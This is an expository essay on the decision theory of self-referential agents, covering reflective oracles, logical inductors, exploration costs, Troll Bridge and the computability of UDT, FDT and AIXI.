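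The search lists all queries in some order. At stage k, it gives each of the first k queries a provisional probability of answering 1, chosen from the multiples of 1/2^k. It runs the programs in those queries for at most k steps, using the provisional probabilities to answer their queries, and abandons any run that needs more time or makes a query outside the first k. Lowering the probability of each answer slightly to allow for rounding gives lower bounds on how often each program returns 0 and 1. If these bounds contradict a provisional probability, the search rejects the whole assignment.

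If an assignment survives, the search moves to stage k + 1, where it may adjust the earlier values by at most 1/2^(k+1). If no extension survives, it goes back and tries another assignment. Rounding the values of a true reflective oracle produces an assignment that survives at every stage, so the search never runs out of possibilities. Each stage has finitely many assignments, so the search returns to each stage only finitely often. The values it eventually keeps converge to a reflective oracle.

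Leike and colleagues describe this as a constructive proof, although the guarantee that the search never runs out of assignments still comes from the fixed-point theorem. The search is also far from practical, since ten queries with 1,025 possible values each have about 1.3 × 10^30 assignments. No program could signal in every case that a value was close enough to its limit, because one could then compute the oracle by waiting for the signal.

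### Why it is not a halting oracle

A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs return, but Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide with every such oracle whether programs halt. Suppose one could. With the limit computable oracle, it would give reliable answers about halting. One could then compute the oracle's own probabilities by asking whether a search for any further large change in a guess would ever succeed. A program could use this to calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite, as before.

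Some reflective oracles encode which ordinary programs halt. Adding different comments to copier() produces different programs, and a reflective oracle may answer 0 or 1 about each of them independently. So some reflective oracle answers 1 about the nth copier exactly when the nth ordinary program halts. By the argument just given, this oracle cannot be limit computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, for any probability distribution over sequences of symbols, some reflective oracle lets a program compute it.

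A stronger definition of reflective oracles also covers programs that may never halt. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.2, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may assign any probability from 0.2 to 0.5 to the program returning 1. For a program that never returns anything, it may assign any probability from 0 to 1. The oracle always supplies a full set of probabilities, but they are partly arbitrary for programs that may not halt.

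### Sentences about their own probability

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz used the same kind of fixed-point argument in 2013 for sentences instead of programs. They wanted a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence of a mathematical language, including sentences about P itself. P has to be consistent with logic, so theorems get probability 1 and equivalent sentences get equal probabilities.

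P cannot give probability 1 to every true comparison between one of its own values and a fraction. Suppose it did, and let L be a sentence equivalent to "P gives L a probability below one half". If P(L) is below one half, P gives that fact probability 1, so P(L) is also 1, which is a contradiction. If P(L) is one half or more, P gives that fact probability 1, so P(L) is 0, which is also a contradiction.

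The 2013 result weakens the requirement slightly. For any fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

If P(L) were above or below one half, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and the contradiction would return. So P(L) is exactly one half. P then assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(L) lies within 0.001 of one half, and likewise for any smaller positive margin. But L is the statement that P(L) is below one half, so P assigns it a probability of only one half. The uncertainty lies at the exact boundary, as it does when a reflective oracle answers randomly about liar().

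P covers every sentence of the language, whereas a reflective oracle covers only the outputs of programs. P is not computable either. A program that could estimate P to within one third could estimate the probability of the sentence "this program returns 1", then return 0 if the estimate was above one half and 1 otherwise. Its finished run would be a proof of what it returned, so P would give the sentence probability 1 if the program returned 1 and probability 0 if it returned 0. In both cases the estimate would be off by at least one half. Logical inductors avoid this problem because their probabilities can be wrong at first and improve over time.

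### Players who have to learn about each other

So far the agents have known one another's programs. In a repeated game, a player may instead assign probabilities to the strategies the others might be using and update on what happens. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth.

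The condition is hard to meet because the best response to a range of strategies often lies outside that range. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some strategies cooperate until some round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is a strategy of the same kind. Leike and colleagues point out that this is no longer true once tit for tat is included.

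With reflective oracles, the range is much larger and contains every strategy that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can compute. It includes all ordinary computable strategies. It also includes best responses to beliefs about the whole range, because a program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action and use one more call to handle ties. Leike and colleagues published this solution in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, judge that it did not correctly state or fully prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's setting. They supply that proof and extend reflective oracles to any finite number of actions and observations.

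Their results cover any computable extensive-form game, in which players make a series of moves and receive observations along the way. Ordinary Bayesian learning brings players close to equilibrium if they know which repeated game they are playing, but it can fail if they don't. Leike and colleagues describe two players in repeated Matching Pennies. One repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by playing the opposite of the pattern, but it starts out nearly certain that any departure from heads will bring a reward of 0 forever, so it never tries one and never learns that it is wrong.

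Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling in unknown games. A player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy under that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again, which makes it explore. For any margin ε, the probability that each player is within ε of its best response tends to 1. With the limit computable oracle, the strategies are limit computable too.

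An earlier impossibility result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seems to contradict this. They change the payoffs of a game by small random amounts. A rational player in Matching Pennies randomises only if both actions have exactly the same value, and after the change this almost never happens. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their range of games is countable, so it does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes. They add that the oracle can assign the missing probabilities of non-halting programs in whatever way makes the two values equal, so the freedom that looked like a defect in the definition helps to answer the objection.

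All the players must also use the same reflective oracle, which is a strong assumption. The program copier() may return 1 according to one oracle and 0 according to another, so a player with the wrong oracle would mispredict the output however carefully it reasoned. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people in general, but speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

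### Agents that predict their own actions

In these learning results, each player predicts the others and then chooses its own action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that produces both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent can therefore learn that another agent tends to act as it does, and can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's.

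This changes the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice cooperates, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. This agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. The causal agents of 2015 defect in the same game. Both kinds of agent can use a reflective oracle to make their forecasts consistent, but the designer still has to decide how the agent uses those forecasts.

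Meulemans and colleagues show that a universe containing such agents is itself one of the hypotheses the agents consider. The agents weigh programs by simplicity, but reflective oracles give non-halting programs arbitrary probabilities, which enter the weighted average without regard to simplicity. Meulemans and colleagues dislike this feature and propose another device, the reflective universal inductor oracle. It answers questions about the weighted average itself, such as whether the predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is greater than p, and leaves out the probability of runs that never produce a symbol. The construction again requires a fixed-point argument, because the programs in the average may call the device.

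The alternative has its own drawbacks. Every agent that uses the device must start from the same prior probabilities, whereas one reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Each program must also fix a limit on its oracle calls before it produces a symbol, so the agents can't plan exactly over an infinite future. They can only look a finite number of steps ahead and approximate the values of their actions.

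An agent that looks ahead a fixed number of steps, k, plans its next k actions and relies on its predictions of its own behaviour after that. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed k there is a computable environment, together with a way of measuring simplicity, in which the agent never settles on the best response to its own beliefs, even though the true universe is among its hypotheses. If the agent looks further ahead and reduces its errors over time, it approaches a best response to its own beliefs.

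Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent does not take. In all of these learning results, the predictions become accurate along the history that actually occurs. The Matching Pennies player that always plays heads correctly predicts its own next move every time, but it never sees evidence against its false belief about tails.

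## Can a program that halts estimate the value of an output it will not give?

A reflective oracle gives a program correct probabilities for its own output, but no program that halts can supply all of the oracle's answers. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) does not require the probabilities to be correct from the start, so it can use an ordinary algorithm. The algorithm produces a logical inductor, the kind of process that Demski's policy selection relies on.

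Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A true mathematical statement follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. A reasoner who meets this requirement must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, and nobody can do that without working out the digit.

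### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. A separate program slowly lists the theorems of PA, and the prices are supposed to indicate which sentences are theorems before the program lists them.

The traders are programs too. On day n, a trader takes the earlier prices as input and outputs how many shares it would buy or sell at every possible price for that day. The time it takes to produce this order must grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and the order must vary continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. If no trader of this kind exploits the market, the sequence of prices is a logical inductor.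 A trader may still win a million dollars from it, as long as its total winnings stay below some fixed limit.

To set the prices for day n, the algorithm takes the first n traders from a list of all traders, limits how much each can lose, and adds up their orders. It then looks for prices at which the combined order cannot make money, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Suppose there is only one sentence. If the traders together would buy below 60 cents and sell above it, the price is 60 cents, where they trade nothing. If they would buy at any price, the price is $1, because nobody gains by paying $1 for a share. If they would sell at any price, the price is 0. Orders have to be continuous because an order that jumped straight from buying to selling at 60 cents might leave no suitable price. For many sentences, a fixed-point theorem guarantees suitable prices, much as one does for reflective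 oracles. Here a close approximation is enough, so the program can try combinations of fractions until one works, and each day's calculation finishes.

### What the prices learn

Suppose a fast program lists other programs, one a day, and all of them halt. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n of "the nth program halts" approaches $1, however long the programs run. If the price stayed at 90 cents, a trader that bought a share every day would eventually make 10 cents on each. If instead PA proves of every program on the list that it never halts, the price approaches $0.

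The result is weaker for programs that run forever when PA cannot prove that they do. For any computable function f, the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" approaches $0, but the price of "the nth program halts" need not. For any single program of this kind, the price of "this program halts" converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. These results don't conflict with the undecidability of halting, because nothing in the market indicates when a price is close to its limit.

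The market can also price sentences about its own prices. For a fixed number p, say 0.3, each day n has a sentence equivalent to "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 30 cents". If the price is 20 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer gains 80 cents. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is false and a seller keeps the 40 cents. If either mispricing kept recurring, some trader would profit without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to p.

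A trader would like to buy whenever the price is even slightly below 30 cents and sell otherwise, but a continuous order can't switch that sharply. The price therefore ends up extremely close to 30 cents, on one side or the other, and the proportion of true sentences can't stay far from 30%. When p is one half, this is similar to what happened with liar(), except that tiny movements in the price replace the oracle's coin toss.

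These guarantees require a lot of computation and are slow to take effect. If a day's market has 100 sentences and the program tries every price for each one from 0 to $1 in steps of a tenth of a cent, it may have to check about 10^300 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". They add that it doesn't choose which questions to work on, and that its good properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they appear.

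The definition of a logical inductor causes the delay. Mistakes on finitely many days can cost the market only a finite sum, so one could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee accurate prices to an agent that has to make one decision on a given day.

### Dividing by almost nothing

An agent program can run the market up to day n, calculate the expected utility of world() conditional on each action, and return the action with the highest value. It always halts. The conditional probability that world() returns u if agent() returns a is

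P(agent() = a and world() = u) / P(agent() = a),

which, as Demski and Garrabrant pointed out, is 0/0 if the agent is certain that it won't return a.

Very small probabilities cause nearly as much trouble. Suppose the price of "agent() returns 10" is 0.0001 in the five-and-ten problem. The price of "agent() returns 10 and world() returns 10" should be the same. If it is 0.00002 instead, the agent estimates a 20% chance that world() returns 10 if agent() returns 10, when it should be 100%. A trader who noticed could make only 0.008 cents on each pair of shares, so traders have little incentive to correct the mistake.

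The agent can therefore hold a false belief that it never tests. Suppose it expects 5 from returning 5 and 0 from returning 10. It returns 5 and gets 5, as expected. A trader that starts with most of the money in the market can keep the estimates at these values with conditional contracts, which refund everybody if their condition is false. The trader's contracts about returning 5 are accurate, and it gets its money back on the wrong ones about returning 10 because the agent never returns 10. It can then do the same the next day. One can construct a logical inductor in which this goes on forever.

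The five-and-ten problem is easy to fix, since PA quickly proves that returning 10 leads to 10. A market that prices proven sentences at $1 and follows the basic rules of logic would get this case right. The problem remains when the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to learn from experience. Benson-Tilsen described a scheme for training logical inductors to predict the results of untaken actions, but he thought it probably suffered from spurious counterfactuals too.

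### What exploration costs

The usual remedy is exploration. Let the agent take each action with a probability of at least ε = 0.01, whatever it believes. While it still holds the false belief, it returns 5 in 99% of decisions and 10 in the other 1%, for an average of

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.05.

Once it has learned the truth, the proportions are reversed and the average is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95.

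Exploration then costs 0.05 per decision for as long as the agent runs.

The agent may take a while to learn. There is about a 37% chance that it makes 100 decisions without once trying the 10. If the trader behind the false belief has $1,000 and loses $10 at each trial, it goes bankrupt after about 10,000 decisions. By then, the agent is 49,000 behind one that knew the truth from the start and explored at the same rate.

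A permanent loss of 0.05 is tolerable only because the worse action is harmless. If returning 5 gave the agent −10,000, the average after learning would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −90.1. Demski (2021) notes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroyed the world. He prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, but such an agent will never try an action it wrongly believes is too dangerous.

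Exploration can also mislead an agent, because anyone predicting the agent can't foresee its random trials. Suppose the agent receives the number it returns plus 100 times the market's probability that it returns 5. If it normally returns 5, that probability is 0.99 and it gets 104. When it makes a rare trial of 10, the probability is still 0.99, so it gets 109. It concludes that 10 is better and switches. The probability of 5 then falls to 0.01, and the agent gets 11. Trying 5 now gives it only 6, so it has no reason to switch back.

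This also applies outside markets. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in 2021 that reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action can only settle on a policy whose actions are the best ones given that the agent follows that policy. Always returning 5 fails this test, because when everybody expects the agent to return 5, it would get 5 more by returning 10.

### Should a deliberating agent predict itself at all?

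These problems all arise from the probability that the agent assigns to its own action, so one might try to do without that probability. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued, for reasons unrelated to programs, that someone deciding what to do should not rely on probabilities for the available acts. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

One argument concerns betting. Philosophers often measure a person's probability for an event by the most they would pay for a ticket that pays out if it happens. If the agent in the five-and-ten problem is offered a ticket that pays $20 for returning 5, it should pay up to $15 and then return 5, since 5 + 20 − 15 equals the 10 it would get otherwise. That suggests a probability of 75%. With a $40 ticket it should pay up to $35, which suggests 87.5%, and with a $2 ticket it should pay nothing. The price depends on how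 the ticket affects the agent's choice, so it doesn't measure a belief. *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) critically examines this argument and a second one, that probabilities for one's own actions are of no use in choosing.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi replies that Rabinowicz overstates both Levi's own view and Spohn's. According to Levi, they hold that unconditional probabilities for an agent's options serve no useful purpose in deliberation, not that an agent contradicts itself merely by having betting rates for its own acts.

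James Joyce agrees that beliefs about one's own acts do not help to justify a choice, but thinks that an agent needs them to control what it does. He also thinks that Levi relies on a faulty way of measuring belief. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the main arguments on Spohn and Levi's side and suggests other uses for probabilities of one's own acts. Liu and Price defend a version of the thesis against Hájek. They think that Joyce and Levi mostly use words such as "belief" and "prediction" differently, and that Joyce's own principle about evidence and choice amounts to Levi's thesis.

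Spohn and Levi's advice is hard for a program to follow. If the program has no probability for "agent() returns 10", the formula above can't give it the value of returning 10, and somebody has to supply that value directly. That takes a function from actions to results, which a human deliberator usually has at the start but Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy lacks. A logical inductor also eventually assigns a probability to every sentence in its language, including "agent() returns 10".

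Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a weaker thesis that fits programs better. If an agent is free to choose, its action is not always predictable, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if the agent never randomises. The contrarian program is an example if it can call the predictor.

### Troll Bridge

Both the chicken rule and exploration keep an action's probability above zero by making the agent ready to take it for a reason unrelated to its merits. Demski (2019), in *Troll Bridge*, shows how the problem he had raised against policy selection turns this against the agent. He credits all of the results to the researcher Sam Eisenstat. In this fuller account, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for any bad reason, such as faulty logic. In the first version, the bad reason is that PA is inconsistent:

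```
def world():
    if agent() == "cross":
        if PA proves a contradiction:
            return -10
        return 10
    return 0
```

Let the agent search for proofs about the best outcomes first, as in the 2015 algorithm of Soares and Fallenstein, and check crossing before staying. PA proves that staying leads to 0, so the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing leads to 10 or to 0. The following argument can take place inside PA:

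1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. From the agent's code, PA must also prove that crossing leads to 10 or to 0. Two different utilities for crossing imply that the agent does not cross, so PA proves that it does not.
3. A false "if" clause implies anything, so PA also proves that crossing leads to 10. PA can verify that this proof exists and that the agent crosses when it does. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
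4. PA has now proved a contradiction. The troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

The agent finds this theorem and stays where it is. Since the agent and the world are both modal formulas, a table of levels gives the same answer:

| Level | PA counts as inconsistent | Agent | Utility |
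|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | crosses | −10 |
| 1 | no | stays | 0 |
| 2 | no | stays | 0 |

The agent crosses only at level 0, where the bridge blows up, so "crossing leads to −10" is true at every level, and PA proves it.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA can't prove, so an agent that acts only on proofs has no basis for crossing.

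That excuse does not apply to an agent that weighs probabilities. Suppose this agent is certain of every theorem, takes any action to which it assigns probability 0, and otherwise chooses the action with the higher expected utility, staying put if the two are tied. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing. If there were a 1% chance of that, crossing would have an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and the agent should cross.

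The agent still refuses to cross. Suppose its logic proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose it crosses. It expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it must have crossed because of the probability-zero rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Once again, a proof that crossing is bad would make crossing bad, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss. If the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile with any chance of safety above about one in ten million, but the agent would still stay.

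Changing the tie rule doesn't solve the problem, because the troll can also punish crossing when there is a tie. Random exploration doesn't solve it either, because a similar argument applies when the troll punishes exploration, as in the version Demski sketched earlier.

Demski also claims that an exploring agent with a logical inductor fails. The agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. He omits the proof of this claim, so it deserves less confidence than the others. A critic of an earlier sketch proposed testing it on a market where a trader with 90% of the starting money wants to cross. The reply was that if the price of a proven sentence jumps straight to $1, the proof determines the price whatever this trader bets.

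Agents that do no logical reasoning can cross the bridge. A reinforcement learner that initially expects the bridge to be safe crosses it, receives 10 and keeps crossing. One that is initially pessimistic crosses only to explore, meets the troll every time and learns to stay away. Demski attributes this to unlucky starting beliefs, whereas the logical agents refuse to cross whatever they initially believe.

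### Replies to Troll Bridge

Some readers thought the agent was right, because it crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea. Such a proof would also prove the agent's own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski compared this with a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the sacrifice is therefore a mistake. Demski later conceded that it can be sensible to expect more bad moves after one that looks bad on independent grounds. The mistake is to call a move bad only because of the bad moves one would expect after it. He could imagine accepting the proof-searching agent's reasoning on this basis, but not the probabilistic agent's.

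Another reader defended the idea that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. If PA proves that the agent won't do something and the agent then does it, PA is inconsistent. Demski did not find this idea absurd in itself, but objected that it leads to poor results and that the agent's only reason for expecting the bridge to collapse is that it already expects the collapse.

A third proposal was to let the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. But the proof is short, and a logical inductor needs a long time to form good beliefs, so an agent that stops early enough to avoid the proof will base its decision on poor ones. Demski's choice of an early stage for selecting policies has the same problem.

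In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he later answers this by separating what the agent expects if it crosses from the conditional probability. The agent stores its expectation for each action directly, 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and acts on those. If PA proved that crossing leads to −10, the conditional expectation would drop to −10, but the stored one could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked good, and the bridge would hold. Since a proof that crossing is bad no longer makes crossing bad, Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

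Demski argues that the two kinds of expectation should agree in every real situation, because a bookmaker can offer any agent for whom they differ a set of bets on which the agent is sure to lose money. The agent should still be free to let them differ in situations it only supposes. Demski wrote that he had not yet constructed an agent that meets both requirements.

Stored expectations also bring back the problem of untested beliefs. Suppose an agent faces a small Newcomb's problem, with $1 in one box and possibly $10 in the other, and thinks its choice has no bearing on the prediction. If it takes only the second box and gets $10, it concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. It may believe this forever, because nothing refunds or corrects bets about the choice it did not make. Demski suggests a new kind of conditional bet that is refunded when its condition is false, but whose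 price doesn't have to follow a proof that the condition implies a result. This means giving up the standard formula for conditional probability even when the condition's probability is above zero, which he calls a radical step.

### How recent work on UDT handles the problem

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when a UDT agent would have no reason to modify its own decision procedure. They still use conditional expectations. On observing o, the agent returns the action a with the highest

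E(u | "I return a on observing o"),

calculated from the beliefs it had before any observation. Read from outside, the condition is either trivially true or impossible. They treat it as a sentence in the agent's own language, and as long as the agent doesn't already know its policy, that sentence is neither.

So the agent avoids dividing by zero by not knowing what it will do. In one theorem by Demski and colleagues, the agent knows that it will take whatever action the UDT rule selects, but not which action that is. The theorem also requires the agent to value that unknown choice at least as highly as it would if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They assume suitable starting beliefs and do not say how a program could compute them.

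Logical induction, their preferred source for such beliefs, does not yet support a satisfactory version of UDT, because UDT decides by early beliefs and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses later information unless it has a reason to ignore it. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. The agent can pay $10 on heads, and on tails it gets $100 if it would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should pay when it estimates the chance of heads to be below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should treat the coin as fair and pay whatever tosses it saw. They want the same behaviour when the new information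 comes from a computation.

A policy would then have to specify an action for every set of prices the agent might arrive at. Each day, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that lists all of those prices is longer than any sentence priced that day. Eisenstat proposed adding rules for these long sentences so that each day's change in prices counts as ordinary learning from evidence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further rules would be enough to adapt the original UDT.

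They also point out a gap in Eisenstat's rules, which allow the agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. When prices change, the agent would have to learn from an event to which it had given probability zero.

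## Do computability limits count against these decision theories in particular?

Critics who call UDT and FDT uncomputable may mean that no program could always find the action the theory recommends. They may instead mean that the theory does not define which action it recommends, or that a program would need far too much time to come close. Each problem counts against UDT and FDT in particular only if causal and evidential decision theory do not share it.

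### Perfect choice would decide halting

*A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* gives a short proof of the first complaint, that no program can choose correctly in every decision problem. An agent must answer YES or NO to whether some program p halts, and it receives 10 for the right answer and nothing for the wrong one. An agent that chose correctly for every p would decide the halting problem, which no program can do.

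For any single p, either the program that always returns YES or the program that always returns NO is right. The theorem rules out a program that is right about every p. Any agent program that always answers also gets some question wrong, because p can be written to call the agent on p and then do the opposite of what it answers, as spoiler() does.

The argument doesn't need predictors or copies. Usually p has nothing to do with the agent, and the answer affects only the payment. Yudkowsky and Soares note that causal, evidential and functional decision theory agree whenever an action is correlated only with things it causes. Under all three, the agent should therefore give the right answer, which no program can always do.

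Arguably, a decision theory only requires an agent to act well on its beliefs. An agent that thinks p will probably halt should then say YES, even if it turns out to be wrong. On this view, the demand for impossible computing power comes from the theory of belief, which all three decision theories usually share. Ordinary probability theory requires certainty about everything provable, and no program can meet that requirement, because "p halts" is provable whenever it is true.

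### How far ideal agents are from computable

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) measures how much computing power various ideal agents need. These agents take actions, receive observations and rewards, and try to maximize their reward over time. They start with a rule that gives the probability of each observation after each action, so none of them has to find one from inside the world, as Emmy does. Leike holds that an ideal agent is useless if ordinary programs can't approximate it, and therefore requires a perfect agent to be limit computable.

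The table shows how much power is enough for three of these agents. (A second-level oracle is a halting oracle for programs that use halting oracles.)

| Agent | What it knows about its environment | To find a best action | To come within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | The exact program, which never stops responding | limit computable | computable |
| AINU | The exact program, which may stop responding | second-level oracle | limit computable |
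| AIXI | Only that some such program is running | second-level oracle | limit computable |

The last two columns differ because of ties. Suppose a program can calculate the values of two actions to any precision. If the values differ, it can find the larger by calculating enough digits, but it can't confirm that two values are equal this way, however many digits it calculates. A program that accepts any action within ε of the best can calculate each value to within ε/2 and take the action with the highest estimate.

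Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI gives some weight to every environment that a program could produce. Leike proves that AIXI is not computable. If it were, a program could compute AIXI's actions and produce an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent takes those actions, and 1 forever once it takes any other. AIXI would learn to predict the rewards its own actions bring in this environment, so its expected reward would fall towards 0. But the weight w that AIXI gives this environment would never fall, because AIXI's observations always match it. AIXI would therefore value a different action at at least w. Once its expected reward fell below w, AIXI would have to take an action that AIXI does not take, which is a contradiction.

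The environment defeats Hutter's AIXI just as the contrarian program defeats a predictor it can call. AIXI does not use logical counterfactuals or try to recognise its copies, so dropping those parts of UDT and FDT would not make an ideal agent computable.

### A problem built to defeat a given theory

Even an agent with a halting oracle can't do best everywhere. A contributor to the forum LessWrong argued that every decision theory fails on some "fair" problem, in which the payoff depends only on the agent's action. A 2015 version in provability logic gives the argument exact assumptions. Choose a theory to defeat, and let b() be the agent program that the theory supplies for this very problem:

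```
def world():
    if agent() == b():
        return 5
    return 10
```

An agent following the theory always matches b() and gets 5. With two actions, a program that always returns the other action gets 10. World programs of this kind are called "evil" decision problems.

The proof assumes that the agent and the world are modal formulas, that the theory refers to the world only inside the symbol □ ("PA proves that"), and that there are at least two actions and two outcomes. Provability logic must also prove fairness, which means that agents with the same action get the same outcome. The fixed-point theorem for modal formulas then guarantees that b() exists, even though its definition mentions a problem that mentions b(). The proof uses nothing else about the theory, so a causal theory written in this form has an evil problem too.

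A table of levels shows what happens with modal UDT. The agent looks for proofs about the higher payoff first and checks action 1 before action 2.

| Level | "Returning 1 leads to 10" counts as provable | "Returning 2 leads to 10" counts as provable | Agent returns | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | no | yes | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | no | no | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | no | no | 1 | 5 |

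From level 2 onwards the agent has no proof that either action leads to 10, so it acts on its proof that returning 1 leads to 5.

Modal UDT does have a weaker guarantee. For every provably fair problem of this kind, modal UDT gets the best outcome if the designer adds a certain finite set of true axioms to PA. Here the axiom "b() returns 1" is enough. The agent with this axiom is a different program from b(), and it can prove that returning 2 leads to 10. But the new agent has its own evil problem.

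In a similar problem, a causal agent beats a UDT agent. One commenter found this unsurprising because the causal agent has to think for longer. The UDT agent could do equally well if somebody told it what the causal agent had decided.

Evil problems make it harder to claim that one theory always wins. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does at least as well as its rivals whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would have behaved, in the problem at hand. The evil problem for FDT seems to fit this description, yet a causal agent that knows what FDT recommends can get 10. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the description can't be read in a way that is neutral between the theories. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem doesn't fit it, since the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box,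 which the agent can't control.

### What FDT leaves undefined

A missing definition is a different problem from uncomputability, because it leaves a program with nothing to compute, whatever oracle it has. FDT's published formula takes its graph of dependences as given, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT has weaker foundations than causal decision theory. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to infer logical dependences, and it is unclear whether Pearl's kind of graph can represent them satisfactorily. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a version of FDT that would use conditional probabilities, but these are undefined when the condition is logically false.

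*Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper in defence of FDT, says that a full specification also needs a notion of similarity between algorithms. It leaves both gaps to future work on the grounds that FDT's verdicts are clear in the paper's examples. In one, the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin who may run only a close approximation of her algorithm, and the paper assumes that the twin's choice would change with hers.

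Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and doubts that these gaps are easy to fill. One of his worries concerns proofs by contradiction. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes implies that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars and that it holds a round square.

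People do seem to reason more selectively than this. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that internet cryptography would fail if P = NP. They accept that, after a proof that P ≠ NP, formal logic would give no reason to prefer this conclusion to any other, but it would still seem right.

A participant in a 2026 discussion of FDT raised a more exact case, the random tests that computers use to find large primes. In the common Miller–Rabin test, a number that is not prime passes each round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes ten rounds less than once in a million tries. Anyone who concludes that a number is probably prime has to consider how likely the test results would be if it were not prime. If the number is prime, that supposition is impossible, but the calculation still works because a theorem about all non-prime numbers supplies the probability, whereas FDT has no comparable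 theorem about predictors.

Schwarz also points out that the agent would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they refute. Its probabilities would then break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is itself certain. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that James Joyce's theorem, which derives expected-utility maximisation from conditions on preference and belief, covers FDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes the rule these probabilities break. The objection has less force against an actual program, which can't follow the rule in any case.

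His third worry is about what else changes when an agent supposes that FDT makes a different recommendation. Suppose FDT recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. If an agent supposes that FDT recommends A in the first problem, it is unclear whether the agent may still assume that FDT recommends B′ in the second. If it may not, FDT could recommend an action in one problem because of the benefits of a different action in another.

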